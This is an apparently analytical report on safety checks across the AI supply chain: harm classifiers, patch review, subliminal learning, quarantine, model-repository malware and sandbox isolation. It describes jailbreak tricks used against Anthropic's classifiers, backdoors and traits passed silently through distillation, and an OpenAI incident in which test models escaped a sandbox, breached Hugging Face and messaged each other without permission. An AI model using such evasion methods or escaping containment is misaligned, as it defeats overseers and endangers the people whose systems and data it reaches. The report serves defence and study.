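The last column matters because each additional sentence is another chance for a false alarm. If the classifier wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless text at each check, and these errors were independent, it would stop 9.5% of harmless 20-sentence answers. Real errors overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but a firm should still measure false alarms over whole answers rather than single sentences.

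A flag after one sentence also doesn't show that the first sentence was harmful, because the classifier may have responded only to the request. *NExT-Guard* (2026) compared two other classifiers with human labels of where the harm began and found that both tended to stop answers too early.

Lenin and colleagues tested whether their classifier was judging answers by the request alone. They gave it pairs of answers to the same request, one safe and one harmful, and the first version judged only 13.9% of the pairs correctly. In its training data, nearly 98% of the harmful answers were harmful from the first word, so the classifier could usually predict the correct label from the request. The researchers then trained a copy on matched pairs, including many harmful answers with a harmless beginning, and averaged the weights of the two versions. False alarms on six public test sets fell from 1,465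 to 912.

This improvement is probably overstated, because the new training material was chosen partly from the classifier's errors on the same six test sets. The final version still missed 30% of the harmful answers in WildGuardTest. The reported time of 0.37 milliseconds per token is a step of 23.7 milliseconds divided among 64 simultaneous conversations. Each customer's text must wait for the whole step, so a firm that holds text back until it is checked would slow down any model that writes more than about 42 tokens a second.

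### Anthropic's two-stage classifier

Anthropic uses classifiers to stop Claude from helping anyone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version, in which one classifier checked the request and another checked the answer alone. This version added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised its refusal rate on ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points.

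Attackers found ways around this separation, as Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). They scattered a forbidden question over several functions in a long piece of code and asked Claude to put it together. They also told Claude to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", so that the answer looked harmless to a classifier that checked it without the instruction. Such tricks often make the model less capable. On a test of hard science questions, one such trick cut Claude Opus 4's score from 74% to 49%, and another cut it to 32%. An attacker may find another trick that reduces the model's capability less.

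Anthropic therefore had one classifier read the answer together with the request, and then made the system cheaper by turning it into a cascade:

1. A probe, which reads numbers that Claude has already computed, follows every conversation as Claude writes. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage.
2. A fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5 reads those conversations. The system combines its score with the probe's, giving them nearly equal weight, and refuses if the result is too high.

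The probe and the Haiku classifier work better together than either does alone. Their rankings of attacks were less alike than those of two separate language models, so each could catch some attacks that the other missed.

Anthropic ran the final system on real traffic for a month from December 2025, as a trial alongside the existing service. It also paid people to try to make each version answer eight forbidden questions. Anthropic counted an attack as serious if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

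| Version | Computing cost (old system = 100) | Share of real traffic refused | Serious attacks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request and answer read separately | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 queries |
| One classifier reads both | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The new system is much cheaper. If the old system in this table cost about as much as the one from 2025, the new one adds a little under 1% to the cost of running the model. Refusals fell by less than Cunningham and colleagues suggest when they compare 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. In their own table, the old design refused only 0.073%, and two of the cheaper or simpler designs refused less than the final one.

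The evidence that the final version is safer is also fairly thin. At the old system's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 serious attacks on average, with about a one in nine chance of producing one or none. It is encouraging that nobody found an attack that got detailed answers to all eight questions in an estimated 1,700 hours of trying. However, someone who needs only one answer could succeed with an attack that this count leaves out.

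The firm's support model also needs other checks, because a classifier for weapons won't detect an invented refund policy. The firm could compare every amount and deadline in an answer with its real policy before sending the answer to the customer.

### The order of checks on a patch

*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) sorts AI programming tools into six levels, from completing a line of code to starting work without being asked. From the fourth level up, the tool runs commands and installs software, so faulty code can damage a developer's computer. At the fifth, a person approves only the result, and the code has run many times before anybody looks at it, so review can't be the first check.

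Suppose customers can't download large invoices from the firm's product, and the model writes a patch. The patch opens any file whose name the customer's browser sends. It fixes the problem, but an attacker can now send a name containing `../` and read files outside the invoice folder. The patch also doesn't check whether an invoice belongs to the customer who asks for it.

1. **Security scan.** A scanner reads the code without running it. It can notice that text from a customer reaches the command that opens a file, and flag the `../` problem. It should also check the names of any new software packages before anyone installs them. Models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, and an attacker can publish malicious code under such a name.
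2. **Automatic tests.** These run the patch and compare the results with what the firm expects. They show whether large invoices now download and whether small ones still do. They will miss both security holes if every test uses an ordinary file name and the customer's own invoice.
3. **A longer run in an isolated environment.** The firm starts the whole product with made-up customers and sends it hostile input, including names with `../`. It also watches for unexpected network connections. An isolated copy has no real customers, so faults that depend on their data or numbers may not appear.
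4. **Human review.** A person who knows the product can ask whose invoice this is, and notice the missing ownership check. A scanner can't infer that rule from the code unless somebody has written it down.
5. **Staged rollout.** The firm gives the patch to 1% of customers, watches for errors, and then widens the group. If 1% of customers make 1,000 requests a day and a fault affects one request in 1,000, the chance of seeing it is 63% after one day and 95% after three.

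Many firms run the automatic tests first because they are quick and many patches fail them. That is reasonable if the tests run in isolation. Otherwise the scan should come first, as with model files. The model also shouldn't be able to edit the tests its patch has to pass.

Human review comes late because it is the most expensive step, and reviewers shouldn't have to spend time on a patch that doesn't work. If the reviewer asks for a change, the new version has to go through the earlier steps again. Rollout comes last because it is the only step that puts real customers at risk. Rollout limits how many customers a fault affects, and the firm can quickly switch back to the old version, but neither helps a customer whose invoices a stranger has already downloaded.

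It is uncertain how often generated code contains a security hole. Jha and colleagues cite an audit of 200 applications built mainly by describing them to an AI, in which more than 90% had at least one vulnerability. That is a good reason to scan such applications, but it is weak evidence about the risk in a single patch. If an application were built from 100 patches and each had a 2.3% chance of introducing a hole, the application would have at least one about 90% of the time. Researchers would also have to audit comparable applications written by people to learn whether people do better. Jha and colleagues also cite research in which developers with AI assistants wrote less secure code but felt more confident about it, so the firm shouldn't rely on the developer who requested a patch to judge whether it needs review.

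### When patches arrive faster than people can review them

If a model writes 30 patches a day and a firm's reviewers can review 20, 200 patches will be waiting after 20 working days. The firm can slow the model down, find more reviewers, or let some patches through with less review.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company that faced this choice. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told developers to double their output with AI within a year. Output meant *pull requests*, which are changes that developers submit for review before they become part of the product. The paper analyses 196,212 of them from January 2024 to April 2026.

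| | Before the push for AI | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pull requests | 1 | 3.1 times as many |
| Number of people reviewing | 1 | 1.5 times as many |
| Pull requests reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests where a person wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

For every 100 pull requests before, there were now 310. People looked at about 211 of them, up from 89, but the number that nobody looked at rose ninefold, from 11 to about 99. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61. Most of the extra reviews were approvals without a comment, and the typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month.

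The researchers found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is some evidence that the company could safely leave part of the reviewing to software, but it is weak evidence about security. Developers reverse a change when something visibly breaks, and the missing ownership check in the invoice patch breaks nothing until somebody exploits it. The study also covers only one company, which was unusually keen on AI, and it can't show whether the AI reviewers or the developers' own care kept reversals low.

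He et al. recommend that companies set targets for review as well as output, and decide in advance which changes may skip human review. A firm that waits until the review queue is long will probably choose the changes that are easiest to approve. Any AI reviewer should come from a different model family than the model that wrote the patch.

### Training on a model's output

In step 8 of the running example, the firm logs its model's answers and later trains a new version on them. It can filter the logs for passwords, abuse and false answers, much as developers do with human-written text. But research on *subliminal learning* suggests that harmless-looking output can pass on traits that no content filter finds.

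Cloud and others reported the effect in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe and repeat the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. The researchers tell a model, the *teacher*, that it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. A program discards every reply that contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators. The researchers then fine-tune a second copy of the original model, the *student*, on 10,000 of the remaining replies. Nobody tells the student about cats, but it often answers "cat" when they ask for its favourite animal.

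A likely explanation is that the instruction to love cats slightly changes which numbers the teacher picks. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises earlier findings that the effect depends on a few positions in the lists where teachers with different preferences would choose different digits, and that it mostly disappears when training skips those positions. Training adjusts the student's weights until the student picks the same digits as the teacher. Since both started as the same model, an easy way to do this is to recreate the internal change that made the teacher love cats. Neither a person nor a classifier could read a message about cats in the numbers.

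Later work found the same effect in more realistic material. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) used eight new tasks, removed references to the animal with fixed rules, and had GPT-4.1 look for any that remained. The student still picked up a preference in all eight tasks, though not for every animal. In the summarising task, a preference for whales transferred almost every time and one for giraffes never did. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that students also picked up a backdoor and a tendency to hack while working on tasks, both far more serious than a favourite animal. These results show that transfer is possible, but they depended heavily on the exact set-up.

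Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. It appeared when they trained LoRA adapters, the most common kind, but disappeared when they trained all the weights or made the adapter much too small or too large. It also depended on the system prompt. In one experiment, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers when tested with the system prompt used in its training, and in 0.9% when tested with a different one.

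That sensitivity is only partly reassuring. A trait that appears under one prompt and vanishes under another behaves much like a backdoor, and a firm that tested its student model with the wrong prompt would miss it. The effect was strongest when the student was trained with an adapter and the system prompt was the same in training and deployment. The firm in the running example might well train an adapter, and would probably keep the same prompt.

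Researchers disagree about whether teacher and student must be related for subliminal learning to occur. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that they must start from the same weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer between models that shared neither starting weights nor design. An experiment in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) suggests that the relationship mainly affects how strong the transfer is. Two students were trained on a million number lists from a Qwen model with a preference for cats, with only one run per setting. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers. The Llama student named them in only a few percent, up from none in 1,000 before training. The paper also cites work in which ordinary written text carried a preference to unrelated models, and support conversations resemble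 such text more than they resemble number lists.

If a filter can't find the trait in the data, the firm needs to know where the data came from. For every logged answer, the firm should record the system prompt and the hash of the model and adapter that generated the answer. It can then leave out answers from models that failed a test or were never tested. It can also choose a teacher from a different model family than the student's, which seems to weaken the transfer of the trait but doesn't reliably prevent it. The records also let the firm trace which later models were trained on a faulty model's answers. It may have to trace several versions, because *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) found that a trait faded only slowly when each student became the teacher of the next.

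A record of origin can't reveal a fault nobody has noticed in the teacher. The firm still has to test the student with the system prompt used in its training, and filter the content for ordinary faults such as passwords. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* also proposes a way to detect and prevent the transfer, and *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* looks for traces of the trait in the student's adapter. Both approaches are new, and a firm can't yet rely on them alone.

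The firm can easily record which model wrote each answer in its own logs, because it knows which model is running when it saves the answer. This is much harder for text from the web, where few authors state whether a model wrote a page, let alone which one. Even the human side of a logged conversation can contain text from an unknown model, because a customer may paste a chatbot's answer into a support request.

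## Holding flagged and untested items apart

If a firm can't tell whether an item is safe, it can *quarantine* the item until somebody has examined it. During quarantine, nobody can deploy the item or train on it, and it can't affect other systems. For example, a firm might quarantine a logged conversation that may contain text from an unknown model.

A firm can quarantine only the items that a check flags, or it can hold every new item from the moment it arrives. Holding everything is safer because an item that people can use during its scan may do damage before the result comes back.

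### From arrival to release or destruction

Suppose an employee of the firm in the running example downloads a model and the file scanner flags it. The firm can handle the flagged model in four steps.

| Step | What the firm does | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Arrival | Computes the hash and moves the file to separate storage | Hash, source, date, and which check flagged it or what evidence is missing |
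| 2. Hold | Denies access to everyone except the reviewers | Who has access, and by when someone must decide |
| 3. Examination | Reads a copy of the file, then runs it on an isolated machine if necessary | Each check, its version and its result |
| 4. Decision | Releases, repairs or destroys the file | Who decided, why, and the hash of any file that leaves |

Access rights have to enforce the hold. If the servers that run models can read the quarantine folder, somebody will eventually load a model from it by mistake.

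A decision to release should apply to one hash, because someone may have replaced the file under the same name. A repair, such as deleting passwords from a conversation, produces a new file, which goes back to step 1. After destroying a file, the firm should keep its hash and the reasons for destroying it, so that it can recognise the file if an employee downloads it again. The firm may also want to keep a few malicious files for testing new scanners, but not material that is illegal to possess.

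### Blocks and warning labels

A firm or a model repository can also block a flagged item outright, or leave it available with a warning.

| Treatment | If the item is bad | If the item is good |
|---|---|---|
| Block | It does no harm | The user loses it and may look for a way around the block |
| Quarantine | It does no harm unless a reviewer releases it | The user gets it late |
| Warning label | It can harm anyone who misses or ignores the warning | The user gets it at once |

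Hugging Face relies mainly on labels. According to *Malware Scanning*, the site scans every file whenever a repository changes. If it finds an unsafe file, it warns users and advises the repository's owner to remove it. An owner who uploaded malware on purpose has no reason to follow that advice. A file without a badge may still be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed, so a missing badge doesn't show that the file is safe.

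Hugging Face can also disable a repository, but this may come late. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a repository that imitated a new OpenAI model and tricked people into running a program that steals passwords. The repository showed about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, before Hugging Face disabled it. The attackers probably inflated that number, so nobody knows how many people they harmed. The program also fetched its instructions from an outside web page, so the attackers could change what it did without changing the repository's files, and a scan that runs only when files change can't detect that.

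A quick response can limit the damage even when a harmful model draws no warning. In November 2026, the security company JFrog found an account that was publishing fake models to steal passwords. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), one of the models had drawn no warning, but Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day. JFrog found no sign of real victims.

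Google blocks some models and labels others in Model Garden, a catalogue from which its cloud customers deploy models. According to Google Cloud's *Explore models*, the company blocks any model that Hugging Face's scans class as unsafe. Customers can still deploy a model that the scans class as suspicious or that could run code from its repository, but they see a warning, and Google recommends a thorough review first.

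The scan results that Qin and colleagues collected from Hugging Face suggest a reason for this division. Blocking the files labelled "unsafe" would have affected about one file in 420, but also blocking those labelled "caution" would have raised that to a third. Google's categories may not match these labels exactly, but a catalogue that blocked a third of its models would probably lose many customers.

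According to Google Cloud's *Use Hugging Face models*, Google also checks each listed model repository daily and immediately removes any that contain malware, though it doesn't guarantee that the remaining models are safe. A daily check can catch a malicious file that the scanner didn't recognise when the model first appeared.

By default, anyone with permission to use Google's platform can deploy a wide variety of models. Google Cloud's *Control access to Model Garden models* explains how an organisation can restrict its staff to an approved list, which in effect puts every other model on hold until somebody approves it.

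According to Hugging Face (2026), Microsoft examines models from the site before listing them in its own catalogue, Foundry. If a model would run somebody else's code when it loads, the companies repair or exclude it. Microsoft then copies the weights once into its own storage, so later changes on Hugging Face don't reach customers. Users can request that Microsoft add a model only if it is in SafeTensors format and has passed Hugging Face's security scans.

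This protects customers better than a label, but it limits their choice. The collection contains thousands of models, while Hugging Face hosts over three million. The process mainly covers code, licences and performance and includes no test for backdoors, so customers still have to test how a model behaves.

### When reviewers can't keep up

Quarantine works only if somebody examines the items in it. Suppose a company receives 10,000 items a day, of which 1% are bad, and its check flags 90% of the bad items and 2% of the good ones. Each day, 90 of the 100 bad items and 198 of the 9,900 good ones enter quarantine, for a total of 288.

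A reviewer who spends five minutes on each item can examine 96 in an eight-hour day, so three reviewers can examine 288. Suppose that an average of 288 items also arrive each day. If items are good or bad independently of each other, the daily number typically varies by about 17 in either direction. Some items are left over on busy days, and when reviewers run out of work on quiet days, they can't use the spare time to examine items that haven't arrived yet. The backlog therefore tends to grow, to about 50 items after 20 working days and about 200 after 250.

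That would be tolerable, since 200 items are less than a day's work. Absences matter much more. Each day that one reviewer is away adds 96 items, and the team never has the spare time to clear them. If each of the three reviewers misses ten days a year, the backlog grows by 2,880 items, or ten days' work for the whole team.

A fourth reviewer raises capacity to 384 items a day and lowers the load to 75%. The team can then keep up on average when one reviewer is absent, and can clear a backlog of 480 items in about five days when everyone is present. Halving the false-alarm rate to 1% would help even more, provided the company still caught as many bad items. Quarantine would then receive 189 items a day, and the load on three reviewers would fall to 66%.

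A backlog creates pressure to release items unexamined. Most people who complain about the delay are right that their item is harmless, because more than two thirds of held items are good. A manager may then decide to release everything that has waited for more than a week. But the check has concentrated bad items in the queue, where they make up 31% of items, compared with 1% of arrivals. If the company releases 32 held items a day unexamined, about ten will be bad, which is as many as the check misses. This would double the number of bad items that get through and shorten the queue by only a ninth.

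Reviewers may also respond by looking at each item for one minute instead of five. This is harder to notice, because the records will still show that somebody examined every item. The company can measure it by adding known bad items to the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch.

Rejecting items is usually the safer way to shorten the queue. The firm in the running example can replace a suspicious support conversation with another one, so it can discard flagged conversations without human review and keep its reviewers for items it needs, such as the model itself. If no one has decided on an item by its deadline, the item should stay on hold or be rejected, never released automatically.

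A public repository couldn't easily do this by hand. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025) reports unsafe or suspicious findings in 51,700 models after scans of 1.41 million Hugging Face repositories. At the rate above, three reviewers would need about 180 working days to check those models, not counting new arrivals. The count of flagged models comes from a company that supplies one of the scanners, and it presumably includes many false alarms, but it helps explain why Hugging Face labels files instead of holding them.

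### Stronger controls for more authority

The same model may be harmless in an experiment and dangerous when it can issue refunds, so Brandes (2026), in *The Custody Envelope Threshold*, proposes a rule for scoring each outside artifact in a particular use. An organisation first scores the artifact's *authority*, meaning what it could do to other systems, from 0 to 3. It then scores its own control over the artifact in three ways, which this report calls identity, entry and withdrawal.

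| Score | Authority | Identity | Entry | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No computer runs or loads it | A link or name with no fixed content | Direct download without controls | Nobody knows where it is in use |
| 1 | It runs in tests without important passwords | A named version that its owner can change | Download by a developer after a few checks | Staff can remove it by hand from known places |
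| 2 | It can reach source code, internal systems or some passwords | An exact version or hash | Only through an internal registry or approved catalogue | The organisation can block or replace it centrally |
| 3 | It can affect live systems or sensitive work | An exact version with a signature or similar proof | Only after compulsory checks, approval and logging | The organisation can quickly find and stop every use, and prove it |

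The organisation may use the artifact directly if

min(identity, entry, withdrawal) ≥ authority

The rule uses the lowest of the three scores because a high score on one control doesn't make up for a low score on another. For example, a valid signature doesn't help an organisation find the servers running a bad model. If the condition fails, the organisation can strengthen the weakest control, give the artifact less authority, or get the missing control from another company, such as through a managed catalogue. Otherwise it should quarantine or reject the artifact.

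The firm in the running example might score three uses of its model as follows.

| Use | Authority | Identity | Entry | Withdrawal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial on an isolated machine | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Allowed |
| Drafting replies and patches that employees approve | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Withdrawal is one point short |
| Answering customers and issuing refunds by itself | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Entry is one point short, withdrawal two |

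The firm has signed its model properly, so more work on signatures wouldn't help. It needs a central list of where the model runs and a way to replace it everywhere at once. A firm can easily concentrate on what comes in and forget to plan how to remove it. If the firm needs to start before this is ready, it can reduce the model's authority by having an employee approve every reply and refund. The second row then applies, and the firm has to raise withdrawal by only one point.

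The example also shows a weakness in the scale. Brandes includes effects on "model-serving behavior" in the top level of authority, so a strict scorer might give 3 points to any model that customers use, even if it can only write text. A more lenient scorer might give 2, and one point can change the result. Brandes accepts that a 2 for identity and a 2 for withdrawal aren't precisely equal, and treats them only as comparable in strength.

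A model with a backdoor could also score 3 on every control. Brandes treats a model's behaviour as a separate question, so the firm has to apply the rule alongside its behaviour tests.

Brandes also predicts that organisations under close scrutiny, from auditors for example, will come to follow the rule. The common habit of installing software by running a script straight from a website is an obvious counterexample, because it scores badly on all three controls yet gives the script a great deal of authority. Brandes replies that this persists mostly where nobody enforces any rule about what may enter. Since the same reply could be used to excuse any failure of the prediction, Brandes proposes scoring the level of scrutiny before checking what an organisation allows. The paper is a preprint by one independent researcher, who has not yet completed the planned test with several scorers and 40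 to 60 cases. A firm can use the scores as a checklist, but nobody has shown that following the rule prevents incidents.

### Recalling what came from a bad item

Sometimes a firm learns that an item is bad only after releasing it. It then has to find everything built from that item, which requires the records of inputs and hashes described earlier.

Suppose the firm learns in June that somebody planted messages in the support conversations it collected in January. It looks up every artifact whose record lists that dataset's hash as an input. It then repeats the search for each artifact it finds, until no new ones appear.

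| Artifact | Connection to the January conversations | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter from February | The firm trained it on them | Stops using it |
| 4-bit model from February | It includes the adapter | Returns to the last version built without the bad data |
| Answers logged in March and April | The 4-bit model wrote them | Removes them from every dataset |
| Adapter from May | The firm trained it on those answers | Quarantines it |

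If the firm hadn't recorded which model wrote each answer, the search would have ended at the 4-bit model, and the adapter from May would still be in use.

The records can only show which artifacts may have the fault. The planted messages may have been too few to affect the February adapter, or their effect may have faded by May. Testing can't easily settle this, because a backdoor appears only with the right trigger. Retraining both adapters on clean data is cheap, so the firm should discard the old ones. A developer whose pretrained model cost millions has a stronger reason to examine it before discarding it.

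Removing an item at its source leaves existing copies in place, and Brandes points out that a model is hard to withdraw once people have stored copies of it or fine-tuned it. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that users had downloaded the five models 2,428 times before Hugging Face disabled them, and that a copy of one was still available on another site, Ollama. A firm therefore has to search its own machines. It can use a hash to find exact copies under any name, but it needs its own records to find quantized or fine-tuned versions.

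Malicious code can also affect files that don't descend from the infected one. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* reports that HiddenLayer, the security company that discovered the fake OpenAI model, advised anyone who had run the model's files to treat the computer as fully compromised, wipe it, and replace every password stored on it. A firm should also quarantine whatever that computer has produced since the infection, because the code could have altered it. The firm can do this only if it has recorded which machine built each artifact.

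### Isolation during tests

Testers usually have to run a held model to examine it, so the sandbox must keep it isolated while it runs. In July 2026, OpenAI's isolation failed during tests of how well several of its models could attack software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models reached the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, where they obtained a limited amount of private data. The main cause was an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release.

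OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox beforehand, but the models found flaws nobody had known about. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. In late May, an internal team saw agents reach the internet without permission. When a related service failed in early July, the security team repaired it and testing resumed, but the people leading that response didn't know the significance of what the internal team had seen.

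OpenAI could have treated the sandbox itself like a flagged item after the first unexplained connection in May, and kept it out of use until somebody had found the cause and approved a restart. The company has since written clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

Outsiders have examined only part of the incident. METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems, published a 91-page analysis. OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the warnings in May and the days after 13 July, when agents gained control of part of OpenAI's research systems. The public depends mainly on OpenAI's own account of those events.

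The tests ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's products have, because safeguards can hide what a model can do. When OpenAI later ran the same kind of test with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, attempts to break into surrounding systems were over 100 times rarer.

Developers can monitor a model without changing the result of the test. OpenAI monitored much of its other work, but not these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI made it after studying the incident.

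The choice of tasks made matters worse. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and some of those may have no solution. Of the tasks the agents discussed in their unauthorised messages to each other, 93% were among those 198. A model that keeps trying to solve an impossible task has more time and reason to look outside the sandbox. OpenAI is now training its models to stop or ask for help in such cases.

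After the incident, OpenAI quarantined the weights of the main model involved. It is building more strongly isolated sandboxes and has added network barriers, so that a single failure can't give a model internet access on its own. It also requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or tests.

A developer should therefore check the isolation before it loads the model:

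1. From inside the sandbox, testers try to reach the internet, other machines and other test runs. Every attempt should fail.
2. They set off a harmless alarm to confirm that the monitoring works and that somebody responds.
3. They use the off switch and confirm that everything stops.
4. Only then do they load the model.

If any of the first three steps fails, the test has to wait. The result holds only for the sandbox as tested, so the testers should repeat the steps after every repair or software update. OpenAI's models found new ways out within days of the repair in July.

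Passing these steps is still limited evidence that the sandbox is secure when the model may be better at finding security flaws than the people who checked it. Continuous attacks by the developer's own models, which OpenAI is working on, are a stronger check than a single inspection, but they show little if the attacking model is weaker than the one being tested. Because the model may still get out, the developer should also keep real passwords and customer data off any machine it could reach.

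The firm in the running example can do this more easily than OpenAI. It can examine a downloaded model on a computer that has no network connection and no stored passwords, and wipe the computer afterwards. The refund tool and its dummy accounts can run on the same computer.

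## Finding the paths that no check covers

A checkpoint can stop only the items that reach it. If a developer copies a model from the internet straight to a server, the scanner in the firm's registry never examines it. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder called the principle that rules out such detours *complete mediation*: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They were writing about people who share a computer and its files. For AI systems, the principle means that no artifact should come into use by a route that avoids the checks.

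Saltzer and Schroeder apply the principle to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. They also distrust systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because the permission may have changed since.

It is hard to confirm that a system meets this standard. People rarely try improper routes in everyday work, so an open one can go unnoticed for years unless the firm deliberately looks for it.

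### A table of routes and checks

The firm in the running example can list every way in which a model, or anything that changes the model's behaviour, could reach customers. It then notes which checks each route includes. The result might look like this:

| Route | File scan | Behaviour test | Signature check at loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal release through the registry | Yes | Yes | Yes |
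| Cached copy on a server | Only before the copy was made | Only before the copy was made | No, to save time |
| Urgent fix at night | Yes | No, it takes too long | Yes, the engineer on duty signs it |
| Adapter added while the model runs | No | Only without the adapter | Only for the original model |
| Model that a developer fetches directly | No | No | No |
| New document in a collection the model searches | No | No | No |

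A server that restarts from its own cached copy of a model will keep using that model even after the firm has withdrawn it. The server should compare the copy's hash with the current list of approved models every time it starts.

The safest urgent fix is usually to return to the last approved version, which has already passed the tests. If the firm needs a new version, it can approve one that passes a short behaviour test prepared in advance, and let that approval expire after a day unless the version has passed the full test.

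**Adapters.** Cesarano and Monperrus point out that no standard tool records or enforces the link between an adapter and its base model. The firm can write its own rule that makes the loading program accept only combinations of adapter and base model on a signed list.

**Direct downloads.** At a meeting in September 2025, ten practitioners from eight companies discussed how malicious software can get in through developers' own computers. One countermeasure they discussed was to cut off outgoing network access once a build has downloaded the packages it needs, so that it can't fetch anything else (Rahman, Acar and colleagues, 2026, *S3C2 Summit 2025-09*). Participants considered this more reliable than scoring packages by reputation, but that was their professional opinion, and they had no measurements to compare.

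An operator can update the documents a model searches without changing the model itself. A false refund policy in a new document can therefore reach customers within minutes, while the model's hash and test report stay the same. The operator needs a separate check on new documents.

Some changes happen without the firm doing anything. If the AI reviewer that filters its support conversations is an online service, the provider can replace the model behind it. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a benchmark on which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months, and users could not return to the earlier version. A firm that relies on such a service as a check should send it the same set of known examples every week and compare the results.

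Routes can also be indirect. Saltzer and Schroeder discuss how to find out whether a user called O'Hara could access a certain file. Someone has to check whether he has permission, and also whether he can change the permissions or change who may change them. Similarly, an engineer who can't deploy an unapproved model but can edit the list of approved ones can get around every check in the table.

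The list will probably be incomplete, even if its writers know the system well. The developer of a system for controlling AI agents, described in *Governed MCP* (2026), withdrew a claim to have covered all 123 routes after a new count showed checks on only 43 of 59. A firm can limit the damage from forgotten routes by making refusal the default, another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles. Its servers would load only models on the approved list. If somebody leaves a good model off that list, it won't load and people will complain. If the firm instead lists forbidden models and somebody leaves a bad one off, the model will run and perhaps nobody will notice.

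The firm can also work backwards from the model files in use. It computes each file's hash and looks for an approval recorded under that hash. If 12 of 200 files have no approval, at least 12 files bypassed the checkpoint, and their download records may show how.

### How developers load flagged models

Public code shows on a large scale what happens when the only check is a scan at the source. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) starts from 16,977 Hugging Face models that Protect AI's database listed as unsafe in January 2026. Most of the concern is about files that could run hidden code when loaded. The researchers searched GitHub for the models' exact names and found 3,757 of them, or 22.1%, in the code of 5,040 projects.

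Some of these references are harmless. The model that appears most often is a tiny one that developers use in automated tests. The next is a sentiment classifier, which appears in 449 projects. Other people have fine-tuned it into 24 more models, only four of which have switched to SafeTensors. Hugging Face hadn't scanned most of the 24, so a developer who chose one might have seen no warning.

To see how programs use flagged models, Nguyen and colleagues selected 1,156 Python files from 817 projects, leaving out test files. They replaced the name of every flagged model with the same marker, then converted each file into a graph, a network that shows where the program passes each value and which conditions control each step. They used an algorithm to find the structures that recurred most often around the marker. They removed any structure that was part of a larger one and sorted the remaining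 195 into four patterns.

| Pattern | How the model's name reaches the loading command | How easily a reviewer can spot it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct usage | The developer writes it in the command | Easily, because the name and the command are together |
| Local propagation | The developer stores it in a variable and uses the variable later | Less easily, because the command no longer shows the name |
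| Method propagation | It passes through a function that the developer wrote | Only by following the name from one function to another |
| Condition-guarded propagation | An "if" statement decides whether to load a model, or which one | The condition can look like a safety check |

The conditions in the last row tested such things as whether the computer already had a copy of the model, and were not safety checks. None of the 195 structures contained a step that verified a hash or a signature. But the algorithm was built to find common structures and could have missed a precaution that only a few projects take, so this result shows only that verification is rare in this code.

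Nguyen and colleagues also counted the places where a program loads a flagged model in a way that could trigger the reported weakness. They found 553, of which 533 involved pickle or similar formats. In 272 of the 533, the developer had used a loading function that offers no protection against hidden code. In the other 261, protection was available, but the developer had either switched it off or not asked for it. The study doesn't separate these two cases, but not asking for protection does no harm if the installed version of the library applies it by default. In 48 places, the developer had explicitly allowed the program to run scripts from the model's repository.

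These figures measure exposure. The researchers didn't run the programs, so they can't tell how many of these lines are ever used. The figures could be too high, because the database they started from relies on automated scans that produce many false alarms, or too low, because the researchers could find only models whose names appear literally in public code. Companies' private code may be better or worse.

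Nguyen and colleagues conclude that scanning model files is not enough to protect the people who use them. The evidence supports this even if many of the flags are wrong, because the warning appears only on the model's web page, and a program can download and load the file without anyone opening that page. The developer may have seen the page only once, a year before the scanner flagged the file.

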